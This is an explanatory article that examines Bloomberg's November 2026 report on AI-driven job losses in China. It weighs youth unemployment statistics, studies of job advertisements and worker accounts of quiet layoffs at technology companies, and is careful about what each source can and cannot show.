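# Bloomberg's November 2026 report on AI and layoffs in China

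## What Bloomberg reported in November 2026

In November 2026, Bloomberg News reported that the spread of artificial intelligence (AI) in China is hurting young professionals most and worsening an already weak job market. China's government wants companies to build AI into the whole economy, but it also sees employment as necessary for social stability. Adoption has been quick, and HSBC analysts put China's rate above that of the United States and the highest in Asia, according to a July Bloomberg article, *China at risk of increased youth joblessness as labour distress spreads* (2026).

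The November report is a graphics feature on Bloomberg's website. The account below relies on *Волны увольнений* (2026) ("Waves of layoffs"), a summary that the Russian economic news agency Prime published on 19 November. The headline is Prime's, and its text attributes to Bloomberg only a single wave of "quiet layoffs" at leading technology companies. Two days later, the Ukrainian technology site InternetUA published another summary, *Штучний інтелект змінює ринок праці Китаю* (2026) ("Artificial intelligence is changing China's labour market"). InternetUA took it from another Ukrainian site, and it contains no figures, so it supports Prime's account of the report's themes but not the numbers.

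Bloomberg had covered the subject since the spring. In April, its article published in The Star as *Unemployment spikes for key Chinese age group as AI use spreads* (2026) quoted Citigroup economists who thought AI's effect on the labour market was so far "largely in sentiment". In June, in *AI Sparks Alarm in China With Call to Protect Worker Rights* (2026), and again in July, the only number Bloomberg gave for AI's effect on Chinese jobs was a Citigroup forecast of eventual losses. By November it was also reporting staff cuts that had already happened and a measured gap in hiring.

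### The claims in order

Prime's summary begins with young workers. InternetUA explains that entry-level jobs consist largely of routine tasks, many of which current AI tools can already do. Cai Fang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institute, warned that AI hits both young and older workers hardest, the business news service Caixin Global reported in June in *How AI Is Rewiring White-Collar Work in China* (2026).

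Bloomberg also reported that China's job market was weak before AI became a factor. The weakness began five years ago, when the property market, until then the main driver of domestic growth, started to shrink. Any fall in hiring since then has at least two possible causes.

The main statistical evidence comes from a study of nearly 10 million online job advertisements, in which hiring for jobs exposed to AI fell by about 10 percentage points more than hiring for less exposed jobs. Hiring may have fallen in both groups, for example by 25% and 15%, and only the gap between them bears on AI's effect. Bloomberg added that the result is consistent with early academic research, which suggested that AI causes a net loss of new jobs and affects beginners most.

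AI exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up. If an accountant's week consists of ten equally long tasks and AI could do six of them, the exposure is 60%. Exposure measures only what is technically possible. The accountant's employer may dismiss people, leave the next vacancy unfilled, or keep everyone and take on more clients.

In the China edition of its *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer*, the consultancy PwC distinguishes jobs in which AI does the basic work and leaves the expert tasks to people from jobs in which AI takes on the complex work. The first group makes up 22% of advertised jobs and is thriving, while the second makes up 52% and is falling behind. PwC also found that the junior roles most exposed to AI were seven times as likely as the least exposed ones to require traditionally senior skills, such as leadership and strategic thinking.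 Beginners can therefore lose out even where the number of junior posts holds steady, because employers now want experienced people to fill them.

Bloomberg also reported a wave of quiet layoffs at leading technology companies in 2026, which affected up to 30% of staff in some departments. In quiet layoffs, a company cuts jobs in small batches without a public announcement, by not renewing contracts or by pressing people to leave. The term had already appeared in June, in the headline of Reuters' *China Inc Deploys ‘Quiet’ Layoffs As AI Adoption Outpaces Job Creation* (2026).

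The same Reuters report, which also ran in The Manila Times as *China Inc deploys 'quiet' layoffs as Beijing promotes AI adoption* (2026), explains why companies avoid large, visible cuts. Beijing wants the productivity gains that quick adoption can bring, but it fears that sudden or conspicuous job losses would endanger social stability. By contrast, Meta and other global companies have openly announced massive AI-linked cuts.

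The 30% figure is the top of a range and applies to some departments at some companies, so it is neither the average cut nor the share of a whole company's staff. For example, if a company with 5,000 employees cuts 30% of a 200-person department, it loses 60 people, or 1.2% of its workforce.

According to Prime, companies make these cuts by merging programmer and designer posts. InternetUA reports that employers now expect designers to understand programming and content specialists to handle generative AI. Li Qiang, a vice president of the recruitment platform Zhaopin, told Caixin that roles are merging well beyond technology companies. Translators, for example, now also have to negotiate and manage communication between cultures. Li also saw new roles appear, with demand for AI product managers up 81%. Merging two posts removes one of them, but the company need not dismiss anyone if the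 second post is vacant.

Bloomberg's other example of work already disappearing is in the short-drama industry, which makes series of very short vertical video episodes for phones. The industry is growing fast, but AI-generated content is pushing out its actors and film crews.

The last claim is a forecast from Bloomberg Economics, the company's research arm, which estimates that about 70 million Chinese workers are at risk of displacement, compared with about 45 million in the United States. The American workforce is much smaller, so the 45 million are a larger share of it. In June and July, however, Bloomberg had attributed a figure of 70 million to Citigroup.

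Displacement is the loss of a job or role because AI now does its tasks. Someone whose employer cuts staff because sales have collapsed has not been displaced, even if the employer also uses AI. In practice the line is hard to draw, as when AI makes a worker's expertise less valuable but other people take over the work. Global Neighbours' *How AI Is Rewiring White-Collar Work in China*, a repost of the Caixin article, describes Xia Xue, whose company replaced filmed short dramas with AI-generated ones and laid off everyone in its Beijing operations team. By then Xia was already editing AI video, but this did not save her job, because the new tools required so little skill that the company could replace her with cheaper, less experienced people.

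### Dismissals, missing vacancies and forecasts

The word "layoffs" in Prime's headline fits only some of Bloomberg's claims, those about people whom a company has dismissed. Associated Press' *His boss asked if AI could replace human coders* (2026) describes one such case. Two weeks after a Beijing programmer's boss asked him whether AI could replace human coders, the company laid him off along with 160 colleagues.

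The study of job advertisements concerns jobs that employers never offered. For example, hiring demand for editing roles was 29% lower in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to Zhaopin figures that Global Neighbours reproduces. Demand could have fallen this much without anyone losing a job.

In June, Bloomberg described the use of AI in China as "widespread but still shallow" and gave 70 million as the number of workers it could displace in the end. That figure is an estimate of possible future job losses, not a count of layoffs to date, and most of those workers presumably still have their jobs.

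The distinction matters most for young people, because graduates who have not yet found work cannot be dismissed and are instead affected by a shortage of openings. Bloomberg's first claim could therefore hold even in companies that have not laid off anyone. Adding dismissals and missing vacancies together would count some jobs twice, because when a company lets a contract lapse and does not advertise the post again, the same job is both a quiet layoff and a missing vacancy.

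### How China measures youth unemployment

The official statistic closest to Bloomberg's first claim is the youth unemployment rate, which is based on surveys of urban residents aged 16 to 24 and now excludes students. Like other unemployment rates, it is the number of unemployed people divided by the labour force, which includes both the employed and the unemployed. The rate therefore depends on who is counted in each group.

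China's National Bureau of Statistics counts anyone aged 16 or over as employed if they worked for pay or profit for as little as one hour in the survey week, according to *主要统计指标解释*, the bureau's guide to its main indicators. It also counts anyone temporarily away from a job, for instance because they are on leave or their employer has stopped production.

A person counts as unemployed only if they have no work, have looked for work in the past three months and could start a suitable job within two weeks, according to *如何理解青年失业率统计口径调整？* (2024) by Shao and Dong, analysts at the broker Guosen Securities. The questionnaire outlined in the Shanghai Bureau of Statistics' *劳动力调查制度主要内容* (2025) includes questions on these conditions and on whether the person is a full-time student. A young person who has given up looking for work counts as neither employed nor unemployed and is excluded from the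 rate.

Until 2023 the bureau applied these rules to students too. It counted them as employed if they did an hour's paid work a week, and as unemployed if they wanted a job but could not find one, as the Associated Press reporter Soo explained in *China starts publishing youth jobless data again* (2024). In June 2023 the youth unemployment rate reached a record 21.3%. That August the bureau stopped publishing it, saying labour force statistics needed "further enhancement and optimization", as Cheng reported in *NBS suspends release of youth unemployment rate* (2023). Publication resumed in January 2024 with a December figure of 14.9%, which excluded students. The bureau also introduced a separate rate for people aged 25 to 29, because most graduates have left university by that age.

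Kang Yi, the head of the bureau, defended the change by pointing out that about 62 million students made up more than 60% of urban 16-to-24-year-olds. Students "focus on studying rather than working" (quoted in Cheng, *Nation's job market remains steady in 2023*, 2024), and the bureau argued that a rate without them gives a more accurate picture of young people entering working life.

This makes some sense, since a student who can't find a weekend job is in a different position from a graduate with no income. But the 62 million figure overstates how much the change affected the calculation. The new method removed only students who had a job or were looking for one, because the rest were never in the labour force and so never affected the rate.

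Removing students lowers the youth unemployment rate only if their own rate is higher than that of other young people. In an invented labour force of 100 young people, 20 of them students, if 8 of the students and 12 of the others are unemployed, the rate is 20% with students and 15% without. If only 1 of the students is unemployed, the rate is 13% with students and still 15% without, so the new method would raise it. Both series for the same month would be needed to know which case applied in China. Bloomberg's *China Says Youth Jobless Rate Excluding Students Was 14.9%* (2024) reported economists' view that the bureau would have to publish historical data under the new formula before anyone could judge the December number. The drop from 21.3% to 14.9% therefore doesn't measure improvement, and a current reading is comparable only with those since December 2023.

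Under the new definition, the rate was 18.0% in September 2026, according to China News Service's *国家统计局公布9月份分年龄组失业率数据* (2026). It fell to 17.2% in October, compared with 3.9% for people aged 30 to 59, according to Eastmoney's *国家统计局发布2026年10月份分年龄组失业率数据* (2026). Such movements are partly seasonal, because the rate is usually lowest in June and rises in late summer, when new graduates start looking for work.

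These figures don't show why people are out of work, so the rate alone cannot confirm that AI is to blame. The rate can also understate hardship, because a programmer who loses a job and delivers meals for a few hours a week counts as employed. David Qu and Chang Shu of Bloomberg Economics were describing this kind of work in June when they wrote that a surge in "flexible employment" was "masking deeper weakness in the labor market".

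## What job advertisements show about hiring in work that AI can do

The study of nearly 10 million job advertisements is Bloomberg's main evidence that AI is already reducing hiring. Bloj (2026) describes its data most fully, in *En Chine, les offres d'emploi s'effondrent face à l'IA* ("In China, job offers collapse in the face of AI"), an article in the French journal Le Grand Continent. The advertisements come from three Chinese recruitment platforms, Zhaopin, 51job and Liepin. The study compares July 2021 to June 2022, before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, with July 2024 to June 2025. The number of advertisements fell by 52% between the two periods, and the number for software developers fell by 71%. The 10-point gap is the average difference between the most exposed occupations, which include developers, accountants, graphic designers and customer service staff, and the less exposed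 ones.

Neither Bloj nor Prime names the study's authors or explains how they measured exposure and what cutoff they used to separate the two groups. Neither gives results by experience level, so the 10-point gap alone does not show that beginners fared worse than experienced workers.

The data also end in June 2025, more than a year before Bloomberg's report. They do not cover the AI tools that companies have adopted since then or the quiet layoffs of 2026. If AI has become a stronger reason not to hire, the gap is now larger than 10 points.

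### How researchers calculate the gap

Studies of this kind usually start from tasks, because AI can rarely do a whole job. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (Chen, Fang et al., 2026) describes the procedure in detail. It is separate from the study Bloomberg cited and much larger, covering 752.6 million advertisements from five Chinese platforms between January 2022 and June 2026.

The researchers began by splitting jobs into tasks. A language model picked out short phrases from a sample of 2.31 million job descriptions, and the researchers merged phrases that meant the same thing. Employers had 797 ways of writing "maintain client relationships", for example. This produced a list of 44,479 tasks and a separate list of 20,721 requirements, such as degrees and licences.

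Another model then scored each task on the lists from 0 to 1 for how far current language models could speed it up or take it over. Greeting walk-in customers scored 0.20 and data analysis 0.75. Software searched all the advertisements for these tasks. An occupation's exposure is the average score of the tasks in its advertisements, with common tasks counting for more. Java developers score about 0.64, accountants 0.49 and food-delivery riders 0.15.

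A task that AI helps a person do faster can have as high an exposure score as one that AI does alone. Handling customer complaints, for example, scores high but depends heavily on human judgement and trust. Chen and colleagues therefore warn against reading the score as a prediction of job losses.

The last step is to sort the advertisements by score and compare how the high-exposure and low-exposure groups changed after AI tools spread. Other things also affected hiring in those years. Subtracting the low-exposure group's change from the high-exposure group's, a method economists call difference-in-differences, removes whatever affected both groups equally.

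In the earlier invented example, advertisements fall from 100 to 75 for exposed jobs and from 100 to 85 for other jobs. Under this method, 15 points of the fall for exposed jobs count as the general slump and the remaining 10 as the effect of AI. This is correct only if advertisements for exposed jobs would also have fallen by 15% without AI.

To see how the gap affects the total, suppose there were 1,000 advertisements at the start, 400 of them for exposed jobs. Advertisements for exposed jobs fall by 25%, to 300, and the others fall by 15%, from 600 to 510, so the total falls by 19%, to 810. If advertisements for exposed jobs had also fallen by 15%, to 340, the total would be 850. The gap therefore accounts for 40 of the 190 lost advertisements, or 4% of the original 1,000.

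The same calculation works with the real fall of 52%. Bloj doesn't give the exposed jobs' share of the total, but if it was 40%, a 10-point gap implies that exposed jobs fell by about 58% and the others by about 48%. Even if AI caused the entire gap, it would account for 4 of the 52 points. Both groups shared the other 48 points of the decline, so the comparison is not evidence that AI caused that part.

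Under the same assumption, however, people looking for exposed jobs have about a fifth fewer openings to apply for than they would if their field had done as well as the rest. In their field, 42 of every 100 advertisements remained, instead of 52.

A gap can also appear when the total number of openings hasn't changed. Suppose there are 100 advertisements for exposed jobs and 100 for less exposed ones, and employers replace 5 of the first group with 5 of the second. The groups now have 95 and 105 advertisements, so the gap is again 10 points, but the total is still 200. Bloomberg compared its result to research that found a net loss of new jobs, but this method cannot establish a net loss without further evidence on the total.

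### Other Chinese studies

Peking University's National School of Development and Zhaopin published their own exposure index in 2024. Li (2025), in China Daily, reports a score of 0.89 for editing and translation, up 0.09 since 2022, and 0.68 for the category that covers human resources, administration, finance and law, up 0.04. The higher an occupation's score, the more its advertisements declined between 2022 and 2024. Zhaopin is also one of the three platforms in the study that Bloomberg cited, so the agreement between the index and the study is weaker confirmation than it would be if their data were unrelated.

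In April, Caixin (2026) published a commentary that drew on 1.25 million Zhaopin job advertisements from the past seven years. It also ranked white-collar jobs among the more exposed to AI, but stressed that this exposure was still theoretical because companies had not finished adopting AI.

Chen and colleagues measured each occupation's share of all advertisements because raw totals are misleading: their record grew from 30 million advertisements for 2022 to 287 million for 2025, partly through better coverage of the platforms. Between the last quarter of 2023 and the first four months of 2026, more exposed occupations lost share. Each additional 0.1 of exposure went with a further loss of about 12% of an occupation's share. The relationship is loose, with a correlation of −0.25 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship), so many exposed occupations did well and many others did badly.

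Tasks that AI can do declined more slowly than the occupations that specialise in them, because those tasks also occur in occupations that are not shrinking. Chen and colleagues found almost no change in the mix of tasks within surviving occupations. Employers advertised for fewer people in exposed occupations, but they did not systematically remove the work that AI can do from the jobs they still advertised.

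Yicai's *China's Labor Market in AI Era* (2026) summarises a July 2026 report by ShanghaiTech University on 743 million recruitment records. The report describes the same 116 million distinct job descriptions and 65,200 tasks and requirements as Chen and colleagues do. The two therefore share a database, so the ShanghaiTech report's new calculation does not independently confirm Chen and colleagues' findings.

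The report calculates how far demand for jobs highly exposed to AI fell behind demand for on-site jobs with the lowest exposure, using September to December 2023 as the starting point.

| Year | Gap in the current year | Cumulative gap | Advertisements missing since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.6% | 1.0% | 940,000 |
| 2025 | 30.1% | 10.1% | 9.05 million |
| 2026 (to April) | 16.9% | 15.1% | 13.59 million |

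According to Yicai, companies only tested AI on a small scale in 2024, cut too deeply in a panic in 2025 and then resumed some hiring. The figures fit that account, but advertisements don't record why a company stopped hiring, and a temporary slump in office work could produce the same fall and recovery. The report cautions that the 13.59 million missing advertisements measure a shift in demand relative to the comparison group, not lost jobs, and that its data cover manual workers and rural counties poorly.

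PwC compared whole companies worldwide and found that headcount grew by 52% at those most exposed to AI and by 36% at those least exposed. This doesn't contradict the Chinese results, since a company can grow while advertising fewer of the jobs that AI can do. The figures are global, so they don't show whether more exposed companies in China also grew faster.

*AI and Labor Market Outcomes* (Fang, Lin and Liu, 2026), a discussion paper from the labour economics institute IZA, uses 1.6 million job advertisements from 2016 to 2024 to measure each Chinese city's yearly demand for AI workers. It combines this measure with nationally representative survey data to examine whether wages were higher where AI hiring was stronger, and whether the effect differed between men and women. A city can hire many AI engineers while its translators lose work, so the paper is evidence about the benefits of AI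 hiring and doesn't test Bloomberg's claim.

An early study by Ji and colleagues covered all new advertisements between September 2021 and August 2023. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), it found that Chinese vacancies were shifting towards jobs requiring skills that complement ChatGPT, such as creativity, problem solving and research. This shift in the kind of work on offer could occur whether the total number of vacancies rose or fell.

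### Entry-level hiring

The ShanghaiTech report has the most detailed Chinese results by experience. Hiring fell more in jobs with greater AI exposure, and this relationship was five times as steep for advertisements asking for one to three years' experience as for those asking for five to ten. By pay, the decline was steepest in jobs offering 5,000 to 8,000 yuan a month. Above 12,000 yuan the relationship reversed, and demand for highly exposed jobs grew. Applicants with less education also fared worse, although even jobs for people with a master's degree declined somewhat.

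The report's explanation is that beginners mostly do work that AI handles well, such as entering documents, basic bookkeeping and standardised communication. Companies used to give newcomers this work partly as training. If AI does it instead, a company has less reason to hire someone who cannot yet do harder work.

This supports Bloomberg's claim about young workers, but a job that requires one to three years' experience is usually not open to new graduates. In Chen and colleagues' data, 49% of advertisements set no experience requirement and another 21% require less than a year, and these matter most to new graduates. Yicai gives no corresponding result for these advertisements.

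Zhang Dandan, a professor at Peking University, also argued in Caixin's *AI Is Freezing Entry-Level Hiring More Than Cutting Jobs* (2026) that AI is changing labour markets around the world by leading employers to create fewer entry-level positions, not to dismiss large numbers of existing staff.

Employers may also be demanding more of applicants for the positions that remain. A study by Peking University and Zhaopin found that 40–45% of applications came from people whose education or field of study did not suit the job (Caixin, October 2025). BiMBA, a business school at Peking University, reports that such mismatches had become much more common even among applicants who were close to being hired. In jobs highly exposed to AI, however, they became less common after ChatGPT's launch, which the study attributes to clearer job descriptions and higher entry barriers. Better matching helps employers,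 but to the extent that it comes from higher barriers, it excludes applicants who might once have had a chance.

Professors at the University of Hong Kong argued in Ma (2026), *AI skills required for 4 out of 10 graduate jobs in China*, that "messy jobs", which combine several kinds of work, may be safer. The ShanghaiTech team sees such jobs as a major source of growth. In a second article on the team's report, Yicai put the number of jobs created by reorganising tasks at about 21 million, or 18.6% of recruitment. Chen and colleagues are more cautious about the same data. Phrases about coordination and reporting are among the most formulaic in job advertisements, so a longer list of duties may reflect a change in wording rather than in the work.

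Prime doesn't identify the academic research that Bloomberg mentioned. The closest American counterpart to the Chinese comparison is by Liu, Wang and Yu (2025), who studied 285 million job advertisements. They found that after ChatGPT's release, advertisements for occupations in which AI can more easily replace people fell by an average of 12% relative to others, and by 18% in the third year. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that American companies that adopted AI came to employ fewer junior staff relative to senior staff, mainly because they hired fewer juniors rather than because more juniors left.

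*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), which summarises that finding, also covers research that disputes the role of AI. When a company stops hiring for any reason, its junior workforce shrinks as juniors move into senior roles and no one replaces them, while the same moves help maintain its senior workforce. A general hiring freeze can therefore look like a decision to replace beginners with AI. Humlum and Vestergaard concluded that AI adoption was not the main reason for the fall in early-career employment in Denmark.

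### The rise in AI-related vacancies

Over the same years, Chinese companies advertised many more jobs for people who build or apply AI, though recruitment platforms differ on the size of the increase. Caixin (2026) reported in April that the average monthly number of new advertisements for AI jobs on Boss Zhipin grew by 8.5% in 2023, 36.5% in 2024 and 74.1% in 2025. The 2025 figure was therefore about 2.6 times that of 2022.

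Growth rates are far higher on Maimai, another platform. Its AI-related advertisements rose 8.7-fold in the first four months of 2026, while all advertisements in what Maimai calls the new economy, a group of industries that includes AI, rose 22.6%, according to The Star's *Smart tech reshaping hiring trends, workplace dynamics* (2026). AI roles made up 26.2% of new-economy openings in January and February, up from 2.3% a year earlier, according to Caixin's *China’s AI Hiring Boom Reshapes Graduate Job Market* (2026).

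Growth in AI job advertisements in 2025 varied widely between platforms. Caixin (2025) reported in December that Maimai's had increased by nearly 544% in the first ten months of the year. Zhaopin's increased by 3% in the first nine months, according to a November opinion article in Caixin (2025). Caixin (2025) reported in October that Liepin's had grown by about 55% in the third quarter.

These figures can't all measure the same thing. The platforms serve different employers, and each can decide which jobs count as AI-related. Those jobs are becoming harder to distinguish because many ordinary jobs now involve AI. In July 2026, Ma reported a recruitment platform's finding that four in ten graduate jobs required AI skills. If a platform counts a marketing job as AI-related once the employer asks for experience with AI tools, its total rises even though the employer isn't offering an additional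 job.

Overall hiring can fall even while AI vacancies grow rapidly, because AI jobs began as a small part of the market. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 of 1,000 advertisements are for AI jobs. If those triple to 60 while the other 980 fall by 15% to 833, the total drops by 107 to 893.

The two trends also overlap, because many people who build AI are programmers, and programming is one of the occupations most exposed to AI. The ShanghaiTech report found that jobs working on language-model algorithms, AI products and robotics algorithms grew, while jobs in older algorithm specialities, such as recommendation systems and risk control, shrank. Algorithm jobs declined overall, so part of the boom is a shift from older specialities to newer ones.

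The best new jobs go to a small group. Caixin reported that new PhD graduates from top institutions who can train language models may earn over 3 million yuan, but that overall graduate hiring and average salaries fell more sharply in spring 2026 than in the two previous years. Humanities graduates from less competitive universities had particular difficulty finding work. Others entered the AI industry through start-ups or less central roles, but AI companies tend to have few employees, which limits how many people they can hire.

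New AI roles on Maimai offered unusually high pay, averaging 61,764 yuan a month in the first ten months of 2025. In Chen and colleagues' data, only 0.7% of all advertisements offered 50,000 yuan or more, and that share includes some annual salaries that one platform recorded as monthly.

The number of people seeking AI jobs has grown faster than the number of jobs advertised. On Maimai, applications rose by about 672% and advertisements by 544%, or roughly 20% more applications per advertisement. On Zhaopin, the number of jobseekers looking for AI work rose by 39% and advertisements by 3%, or about 35% more jobseekers per advertisement. The growth in AI job advertisements differs enormously between the two platforms, but applicants' chances got worse on both.

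There are some signs that AI jobs are opening to a wider range of people. Non-technical roles, in fields such as product management, law, finance and marketing, rose from 12% of Maimai's AI advertisements in 2024 to about 17% in the first ten months of 2025. Campus recruitment for AI roles expanded beyond internet companies in early 2026, according to China Daily's *AI-related hiring rises as roles expand* (2026). China Daily's *AI acumen a must-have for tech jobs* (2026) reported that by September, employers were shifting from hiring people who train models towards hiring people who put them to use. Whether a dismissed bookkeeper or translator can move into such a role depends largely on retraining.

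Caixin reported that the number of recent graduates applying for sales and customer service jobs on Liepin rose by 25% in a year. Customer service is one of the occupations exposed to AI in the study that Bloomberg cited, so these graduates may be turning to a fallback that is also shrinking.

### Whether the advertisements show an effect of AI

The number of advertisements can differ from the number of hires, because an employer may leave an advertisement online after filling the job, hire several people through it or hire no one. The same job can also appear many times, in different cities or on different platforms. Chen and colleagues' 752.6 million advertisements contain 116 million distinct descriptions, so each text appears about six and a half times on average. The link between exposure and decline became stronger when they counted each description only once, so repeated advertisements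 don't explain their result.

The 52% fall that Bloj reports comes from three platforms, which don't include Boss Zhipin. If employers moved their advertisements from those three to a competitor, the count would drop even if companies were hiring as many people as before. The 10-point gap is less vulnerable, because it would be affected only if employers of accountants and programmers, say, moved more often than employers of nurses and drivers.

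Online advertisements also do not reflect the actual mix of jobs in China. Information technology and software account for 13% of the advertisements in Chen and colleagues' data but only 1.7% of employment in the 2020 census. Farming, which employs about a fifth of workers, is almost absent. A given percentage fall in advertisements therefore does not imply an equal fall in hiring across the country.

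Records of actual hires would settle some of these questions. In the United States, the Census Bureau paper *You're (not) Hired* used such records to find that hiring of early-career workers dropped abruptly around ChatGPT's release, relative to hiring of older workers in the same industries. It estimates that monetary policy may explain up to a quarter of the relative decline in young workers' employment, but finds no evidence that it explains the rapid fall in hiring at the most exposed companies. Chen and colleagues point out that China largely lacks comparable data sources. This is one reason so much of the Chinese debate relies on job advertisements.

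Timing is a more serious problem for the claim that AI caused the gap. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) raises this objection. If exposed occupations were already doing worse than others, comparing one year before ChatGPT with one year after it will attribute the earlier trend to AI. Bloomberg's two periods are too few to rule this out. The starting year also matters, because if technology companies were hiring unusually many people in 2021–22, some of the later fall in developer jobs was a return to normal.

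The Chinese studies also disagree about when the effect began. The Peking University and Zhaopin index was already associated with falling advertisements between 2022 and 2024. But according to the ShanghaiTech report, companies were only experimenting with AI in 2024, and the gap that year was just 2.6%. If that is right, AI can explain little of the earlier decline, and half of Bloomberg's later period, which began in July 2024, came before AI had much effect on hiring.

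Another difficulty is that the jobs AI can do are mostly desk jobs. In Chen and colleagues' scores, exposure has a correlation of −0.75 with the need for manual skill. Sorting jobs by exposure is therefore nearly the same as separating office work from hands-on work, and anything that hurts office hiring more than hiring at building sites, hospitals or delivery services will look like an effect of AI. The ShanghaiTech report's comparison group consists of on-site jobs, so it doesn't remove this problem. In that report, the need for manual skill (correlation 0.55) and physical presence (0.53) predicted growth in an occupation's share of hiring slightly better than AI exposure (−0.47) predicted decline.

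Exposed occupations are also concentrated in industries that were struggling for reasons other than AI. The property slump reduced demand for sales and office staff, and regulators had restricted private tutoring and put pressure on internet companies from around 2021. Chen and colleagues tested part of this explanation by leaving out property, construction, and information technology and software. The average exposure of advertised work still declined after mid-2024, so those three industries cannot fully explain the decline. However, the deepest contractions included sales jobs, which companies also cut when customers stop buying. Chen and colleagues conclude that their results are as consistent with an ordinary fall in demand as with the spread of AI.

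## How Chinese technology companies cut staff without announcing layoffs

Chinese companies seldom announce dismissals, and job advertisements don't record them, so the evidence comes from workers, many of them anonymous, and from the staff numbers in annual reports. The workers describe small cuts that AI made possible. Alibaba had the largest fall in headcount, mainly because it sold a chain of hypermarkets.

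Chinese technology companies call such cuts *youhua*, or "optimisation", a word that workers have dreaded for years, according to *For China's tech workers, AI 'optimisation' sounds like 'unemployment'* (Chen, 2026), an article in the South China Morning Post. Companies often soften it further with phrases such as "organisational restructuring". When a manager says that a team will be optimised, some of its members may be about to lose their jobs, and the word doesn't indicate why. The term is older than the current AI tools, but by 2026, Chen writes, employees had come to worry less about whether they were performing well than about whether AI could do their job.

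### From AI tools to dismissals

Reuters' June 2026 report, *China Inc deploys 'quiet' layoffs in AI adoption*, gives the fullest description of the process. It draws on the accounts of nine workers in technology, entertainment and advertising. One of them is Liu, a 26-year-old contractor in Hangzhou who works for a large internet company. She withheld her full name and the company's because the subject is sensitive.

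Liu's employer ordered its staff to use AI tools, including OpenClaw, an AI agent that spread rapidly through China in 2026. An AI agent is a program that carries out a series of steps on a computer instead of only answering questions. In March, after giving the order, the company began quietly firing contractors. It also began to hire fewer graduates. Liu told Reuters that OpenClaw could completely replace the tasks most people do. Once someone has written all their workflows into it, she said, "they can basically be fired".

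Liu didn't know how many contractors the company had dismissed, and a contractor may not know why managers chose particular people. Her account is therefore better evidence of the order of events than of their scale or cause. It also describes one company both dismissing people and offering fewer entry-level jobs, the two practices Bloomberg reported.

Other workers have described further steps, but at different workplaces, and none of them described a company that took every step.

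One step is to track how much AI each employee uses. A data engineer at a Chinese technology giant told Reuters that his manager began ranking employees in March by the number of tokens they used. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, so the count measures how much work someone gives to AI but not the quality of the results. An employee could rise in the ranking by giving the system pointless tasks. The manager planned to use the figures in performance reviews and promotions. The engineer called this "relatively forced" and felt closer to being replaced, but he did not report anyone losing a job over a low ranking.

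Workers then hand their tasks over to the system. Caixin Global interviewed a data analyst, identified by the pseudonym Wu Qiong, who worked at a web-development company that had moved into AI a year earlier. At her boss's request, Wu automated her repetitive data reports, which then ran without her. In April the company eliminated her entire 50-person department and, by her estimate, laid off more than 60% of its staff. She took a job in traditional manufacturing for 30% less pay.

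Wu's case is close to what Liu described, but her employer had another reason to cut staff. Its AI business was unprofitable because token prices were rising while clients' budgets stayed the same. Wu had also automated only her own reports, so that automation doesn't explain why the other 49 people in the department had to leave.

Companies also merge jobs, as in Bloomberg's example of the programmer and the designer. Caixin interviewed a 35-year-old visual designer, whom it called Li Meng. An online healthcare company had laid her off after eight years. When she looked for a new job, employers wanted one person to do visual design, video editing, social media and AI image generation. They had cut the monthly salary from about 10,000 yuan to between 5,000 and 8,000, and expected projects in five days instead of ten. An intern at a technology company said product managers, who decide what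 a product should do, now also had to learn AI coding tools and submit code.

Companies seem to dismiss contractors first. Besides Liu's employer, Caixin described several music streaming platforms that dismissed the outsourced workers who sorted and labelled their songs because they believed AI could do the work. Yang Ru (also a pseudonym), who works for a music distributor, noticed that the platforms now took half a day to answer questions they had once answered in five minutes. She later learned that the platforms' own employees, not AI, had taken over the contractors' work.

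Contractors are also easier to remove without attracting attention. In November 2025, before OpenClaw took off, Caixin's *Outsourced Staff at China's Tech Giants Face Soft Dismissals* described "benching", in which employers take outsourced workers off their projects, pay them very little and press them to resign, which leaves no layoff to announce if they do.

Companies cut permanent employees more gradually. An engineer in Alibaba's cloud division told Reuters that AI-driven cuts had begun in parts of the company. He expected them to continue through small reductions and by not replacing people who leave, rather than through one mass layoff. Alibaba did not respond to Reuters. A senior manager at a large financial technology company said that every big technology company in China was already restructuring, and that AI had largely replaced marketing jobs and front-end jobs, which involve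 building the parts of a website or app that users see. This sweeping claim comes from one anonymous person and is mostly about companies where that person doesn't work. He Shujing, an analyst at the consultancy Plenum, expected AI to reduce hiring but thought large companies would be cautious about cutting staff directly.

Attrition alone can shrink a company considerably. If 10% of a company's 20,000 employees leave voluntarily in a year and it fills only half of those 2,000 vacancies, it loses 1,000 people, or 5% of its staff, without dismissing anyone. Large layoffs also bring extra legal duties, which gives companies another reason to cut staff gradually.

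Fei Zhaojun, the 40-year-old Beijing software engineer in the Associated Press report, lost his job more abruptly. His company laid him off with about 160 colleagues two weeks after his boss asked about replacing human coders. Until recently, Fei had doubted that AI could program perfectly, though his bosses thought it came close enough. He now agrees that AI can replace mid-level coders in most cases, and he thinks people have to use it because everyone else does. He is taking a career break and making short videos about ordinary people's lives, which do not earn him a living.

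The Associated Press does not name Fei's employer or give the company's reasons for the layoff. The boss's question suggests that managers were thinking about replacing programmers with AI. But companies usually need more than two weeks to plan a layoff of 160 people, so the managers may already have decided on it, because of AI or for another reason. The layoff was also larger than the small batches that Reuters describes, so Fei's case is weaker evidence of how quiet layoffs work than of his managers' interest in AI.

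Bloomberg's report also describes Wang Zhicheng, who wrote scripts for a company that makes educational videos for children. After its parent company laid off about half of the 13 scriptwriters, Wang resigned and opened his own studio, where he makes picture books. Because he resigned, he would not appear in any count of layoffs.

### Where the 30% figure comes from

Prime does not name any company or department for Bloomberg's claim that cuts affected up to 30% of staff. Almost a year earlier, Caixin's *Tech Brief (Dec. 1)* (2025) reported a similar figure for the search engine company Baidu. Baidu employees told Caixin that the company was cutting 10% to 25% of staff in various business lines and nearly 30% in some departments. Caixin called this Baidu's largest workforce reduction in recent years.

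Other reports on Baidu give similar ranges. Asia Times, citing Chinese media, put the cuts in some non-core departments at 20–30%. In a Reuters story relayed by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, two of six people with knowledge of the plans said some units could lose up to 40% of their staff, depending partly on the units' performance and strategic importance.

Baidu is thus the best-documented candidate for Bloomberg's figure, but its cuts began in November 2025, while Bloomberg described a wave in 2026 at several leading companies. Bloomberg may have had newer information from other companies, or it may have included cuts at Baidu that continued into 2026. None of these reports describes the departments more precisely than "non-core".

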